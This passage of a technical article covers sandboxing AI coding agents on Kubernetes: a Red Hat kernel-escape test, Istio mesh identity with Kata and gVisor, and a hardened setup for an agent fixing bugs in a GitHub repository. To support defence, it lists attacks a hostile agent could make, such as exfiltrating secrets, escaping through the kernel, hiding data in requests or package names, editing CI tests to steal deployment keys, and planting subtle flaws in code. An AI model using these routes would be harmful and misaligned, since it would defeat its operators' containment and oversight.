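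### The kernel beneath the credential holder

Moving a key out of the agent's container protects the key only while the agent can't escape the container. Ordinary containers share the node's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw can expose the credentials of everyone who uses the ztunnel or a shared API proxy on that node.

Red Hat engineers tested an agent sandbox against a flaw of this kind. They ran the same coding agent in three pods on OpenShift 4.21. One pod had a virtual machine around it, one had OpenShell and one had both. They then ran two attacks in each pod.

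In the first attack, they ran a command that sent the pod's environment variables to an outside server. They ran it directly instead of asking the agent to, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would refuse. The second attack used CVE-2026-31431, a Linux flaw disclosed in 2026 that an unprivileged program can exploit with a 732-byte Python script. The flaw lets the program alter the kernel's cached copy of a file. Containers built from the same image layer share these cached copies, so the change can appear in other containers.

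| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send secrets to an outside server | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Alter a file in another container through the kernel | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

Red Hat describes the second failure as a compromise of the host. In its test, another container on the node read the altered contents of a marker file, which is less serious than stealing a key. An attacker could do more damage by altering a program that a privileged container is about to run. Red Hat sells the virtual machine product it tested and tried only one kernel exploit, but the result is consistent with the difference between the two boundaries.

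OpenShell's proxy shared a kernel with the agent in that test. A supervisor in a separate pod still shares the agent's kernel if Kubernetes puts both pods on the same node. To give them separate kernels, the operator has to run the supervisor on another node or put the agent in a virtual machine.

Kata Containers, the basis of Red Hat's product, runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own guest kernel. An attacker who exploits the guest kernel controls the virtual machine but needs another flaw, usually in the software that runs it, to reach the node. gVisor, originally from Google, is an ordinary program that acts as a kernel for the application and handles most of its system calls (requests to the operating system) itself. An attacker has to break out of gVisor before attacking the node's kernel.

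Neither controls what an agent sends over the network. In Red Hat's test, the virtual machine did not stop the secrets from leaving because it handles traffic as packets and can't distinguish a stolen password from a request to a model provider.

An option with less overhead is a user namespace, which makes the administrator account in a container an unprivileged user on the node. NVIDIA recommends it for OpenShell on clusters without GPUs. It limits what an attacker can do after some kinds of escape, but the container still uses the node's kernel, and an attacker needs no privileges to exploit CVE-2026-31431.

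### Does ambient redirection work with gVisor and Kata?

The designs of both runtimes suggest that, with default settings, an operator can't combine a virtual machine for each agent with a mesh key in ztunnel, because an agent's traffic would bypass Istio's redirection rules.

Those rules are in the pod's network namespace on the node. For outgoing traffic, they act on connections that the node's kernel opens for the pod. An application in a Kata virtual machine instead opens its connections in the guest kernel, which sends finished packets to a virtual network card. Kata's default setup passes these packets directly to the pod's network interface, before Linux applies the kind of firewall rules that Istio uses. Incoming packets take the same shortcut in the other direction.

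gVisor has its own network stack and normally writes finished packets directly to the pod's interface, so they should also miss the rules. It has another mode that uses the node's network stack, in which the redirection should work. That mode exposes more of the node's kernel to the agent, which weakens the reason for using gVisor.

These conclusions are inferred from how the runtimes handle packets, not from a test with ambient mode, so an operator should test the exact versions and settings in use. The operator should create a service that admits only the sandboxed pod's identity, call it from inside the sandbox, and look for the pod's SPIFFE ID in ztunnel's log. The operator should also call the sandboxed pod from a program that the pod's rules forbid. Checking that ztunnel's three ports are open in the pod's namespace isn't enough, because traffic can still bypass them.

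If redirection fails, the agent's calls have no mesh identity, and the mesh doesn't protect its pod from incoming calls. Legitimate callers in the mesh also can't reach the pod, because their tunnels to port 15008 end at the guest kernel, where no program is listening. Network policies should still apply.

The sidecar layout avoids the problem if a setup container writes the redirection rules. Kata runs all of a pod's containers in one virtual machine, so the application, the sidecar and the rules are all inside it. But this also puts the mesh key in the same virtual machine as the hostile code.

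An operator could keep the key outside the agent's pod by running a relay, a small forwarding proxy in an ordinary pod, and using a network policy to make it the only destination the agent can reach. Istio would capture the relay's traffic as usual. If each agent has its own relay with its own service account, the relay's SPIFFE ID identifies that agent. OpenShell's separate supervisor already fills this role, though the operator would also have to test it in the mesh.

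### One identity per session

Suppose a company runs 5,000 agent sessions a day under one service account. They all have the same SPIFFE ID, so a waypoint can't let one session use a repository and deny it to another. If a session starts behaving suspiciously, the operator can delete its pod but can't write a mesh rule that blocks only that session.

Agent platforms usually identify each sandbox in some other way. Cloudflare gives the Worker a sandbox ID, and LangSmith includes the sandbox's identity in its requests for credentials. In NVIDIA's *Set Up OpenShell on Kubernetes*, the standard installation creates one service account for sandbox pods. OpenShell distinguishes the pods by signed tokens, each valid for one run of one sandbox. If an operator added those pods to an Istio mesh, they would all have the same Istio identity. Hermes makes one placeholder for each API key, apparently the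 same for every sandbox, so the placeholder doesn't identify the sender.

Giving each session its own service account solves this for Istio but requires more certificates. Suppose the 5,000 sessions run on 20 nodes and each lasts less than 12 hours. With one account and a 24-hour certificate renewed halfway through, the nodes request about 40 certificates a day. With an account per session, they request 5,000, or about 3.5 a minute on average. That average seems modest for a certificate authority, but 500 agents starting together would trigger 500 requests at once.

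The delay from a certificate request may matter more than the load it adds. Red Hat (2026) says that its version of the Agent Sandbox project for Kubernetes can supply a sandbox in milliseconds from a pool prepared in advance. Requesting a certificate when the sandbox is supplied could take up a noticeable share of the start-up time, although the request would still be short compared with the agent's first call to a model.

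The platform can hide this delay by preparing pods in advance. Kubernetes doesn't allow a pod's service account to change after the pod is created, so each prepared pod needs its own account from the start, such as `agent-017`. Ztunnel requests the certificate while the pod waits in the pool. When a session begins, the platform assigns it the pod and adds the rules for that session's work. It also records which session used `agent-017`, so that operators can match log entries to sessions later. After the session, it deletes the rules and the pod before reusing the account.

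Many operators won't need a separate account for each session. If ten sessions work on the same repository with the same permissions, they can share an account without gaining access to anything new. An account for each repository or customer may be enough, as long as the platform can still stop one pod and trace its requests.

#### The cost of separate proxies

None of the product documents discussed here compares the overhead of one proxy per sandbox with that of a shared proxy. Cloudflare calls the delay from its proxy "extremely minimal" but gives no figure. The estimates quoted earlier for ambient mode are for ordinary services rather than agents.

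A rough calculation suggests that the memory saving matters less for coding agents. If an idle proxy needs 50 MB and a node runs 40 agents, sharing one proxy would save about 2 GB. If each agent needs 4 GB to compile programs and run tests, the agents use 160 GB, so the saving is little more than 1%. With thousands of tiny sandboxes that each run a short script, separate proxies would use a much larger share of the memory.

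### An arrangement for a coding agent

Suppose the shop wants an agent to fix bugs in one GitHub repository, `shop/website`. The agent copies the code, changes it, runs the tests, pushes a branch and opens a pull request for a human to review. It needs GitHub, a model provider and an internal copy of the package registry. The operator could set it up like this:

1. The agent's pod runs in a Kata virtual machine. If ambient redirection fails there, the pod connects to its own relay.
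2. The pod runs on nodes reserved for agents, while the waypoint and istiod run elsewhere.
3. The agent has its own service account, `agent-website`, with no Kubernetes permissions and no mounted token. If there is a relay, the relay uses this account and the agent's pod gets a different one with no access.
4. A network policy blocks all outgoing traffic except the path to the waypoint and to a DNS server that answers only for internal names.
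5. A waypoint used only by this agent admits only `agent-website`. It holds the GitHub token and the model provider's key, in a Kubernetes namespace where the agent has no access. It also forwards requests to the package registry.
6. The GitHub token covers only `shop/website` and only the permissions needed to push code and open pull requests.

The shop can handle the token the way LangChain describes for its own coding agent, Open SWE. The platform registers as an application with GitHub, obtains a short-lived token outside the sandbox, and gives it to the proxy. The platform has to replace the token before it expires, but can do so without changing anything in the sandbox.

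Git normally contacts GitHub over HTTPS, which the waypoint can't read. A setting in Git can replace the GitHub address with a made-up internal hostname that uses plain HTTP, as `support` did for its model provider. When the agent pushes a branch, the waypoint adds the token and opens a TLS connection to GitHub.

Permission to contact `github.com` would be too broad, because a hostile program could use an attacker's GitHub token to push the shop's code to the attacker's repository. The waypoint should therefore overwrite any credentials in the agent's requests and allow only paths that belong to `shop/website`. The same applies to the model provider.

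Path rules don't work for GitHub's GraphQL interface, where every request uses the same path and names the repository in the body. The operator can block this interface and have the agent use the REST interface instead. If the agent needs GraphQL, only the limits on the token keep it away from other repositories, unless the proxy can also inspect the request body.

| Part | Attack it stops | Attack that remains |
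|---|---|---|
| Kata virtual machine | A Linux kernel exploit gives the agent control of the node | The agent exploits the virtual machine software |
| Dedicated nodes | An agent that reaches the node copies the keys of `payments` | It copies the mesh keys of other agents on that node |
| Own service account | The agent uses another agent's access | The agent misuses its own access while it runs |
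| Default-deny egress | The agent sends the shop's code to an attacker's server | It hides data in requests to permitted services |
| Dedicated waypoint | The agent copies the GitHub token or uses an attacker's token | It exploits the waypoint and gets this agent's credentials |
| Narrow token | A stolen token gives access to other repositories | A thief changes `shop/website` until the token expires |

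The package registry remains a risk because an agent can download a hostile package from it or hide data in the names of the packages it requests. If the internal registry looks up unknown names on the public one, that data leaves the cluster. A fixed list of approved packages prevents this, but the agent then can't add a new package without help.

The agent can also leak information through the repository. If `shop/website` is public, anyone can read what the agent writes in a branch or pull request. The operator should keep customer data and internal documents out of the sandbox, because the waypoint can't distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains a secret.

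The agent can also attack the systems that process its work. Many companies run tests automatically when someone pushes a branch, often on machines that hold deployment keys. A hostile agent could change a test to send those keys to an attacker, and the test would run outside the sandbox. The shop should test the agent's branches on machines without secrets or direct internet access, and prevent the agent from editing the files that configure those tests.

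A subtle flaw in the proposed code is harder to stop. The agent might weaken a password check while fixing an unrelated bug, and GitHub would accept the push because the token permits it. The shop can require a human to approve every change before it is merged into the main branch, but the reviewer could miss the flaw.
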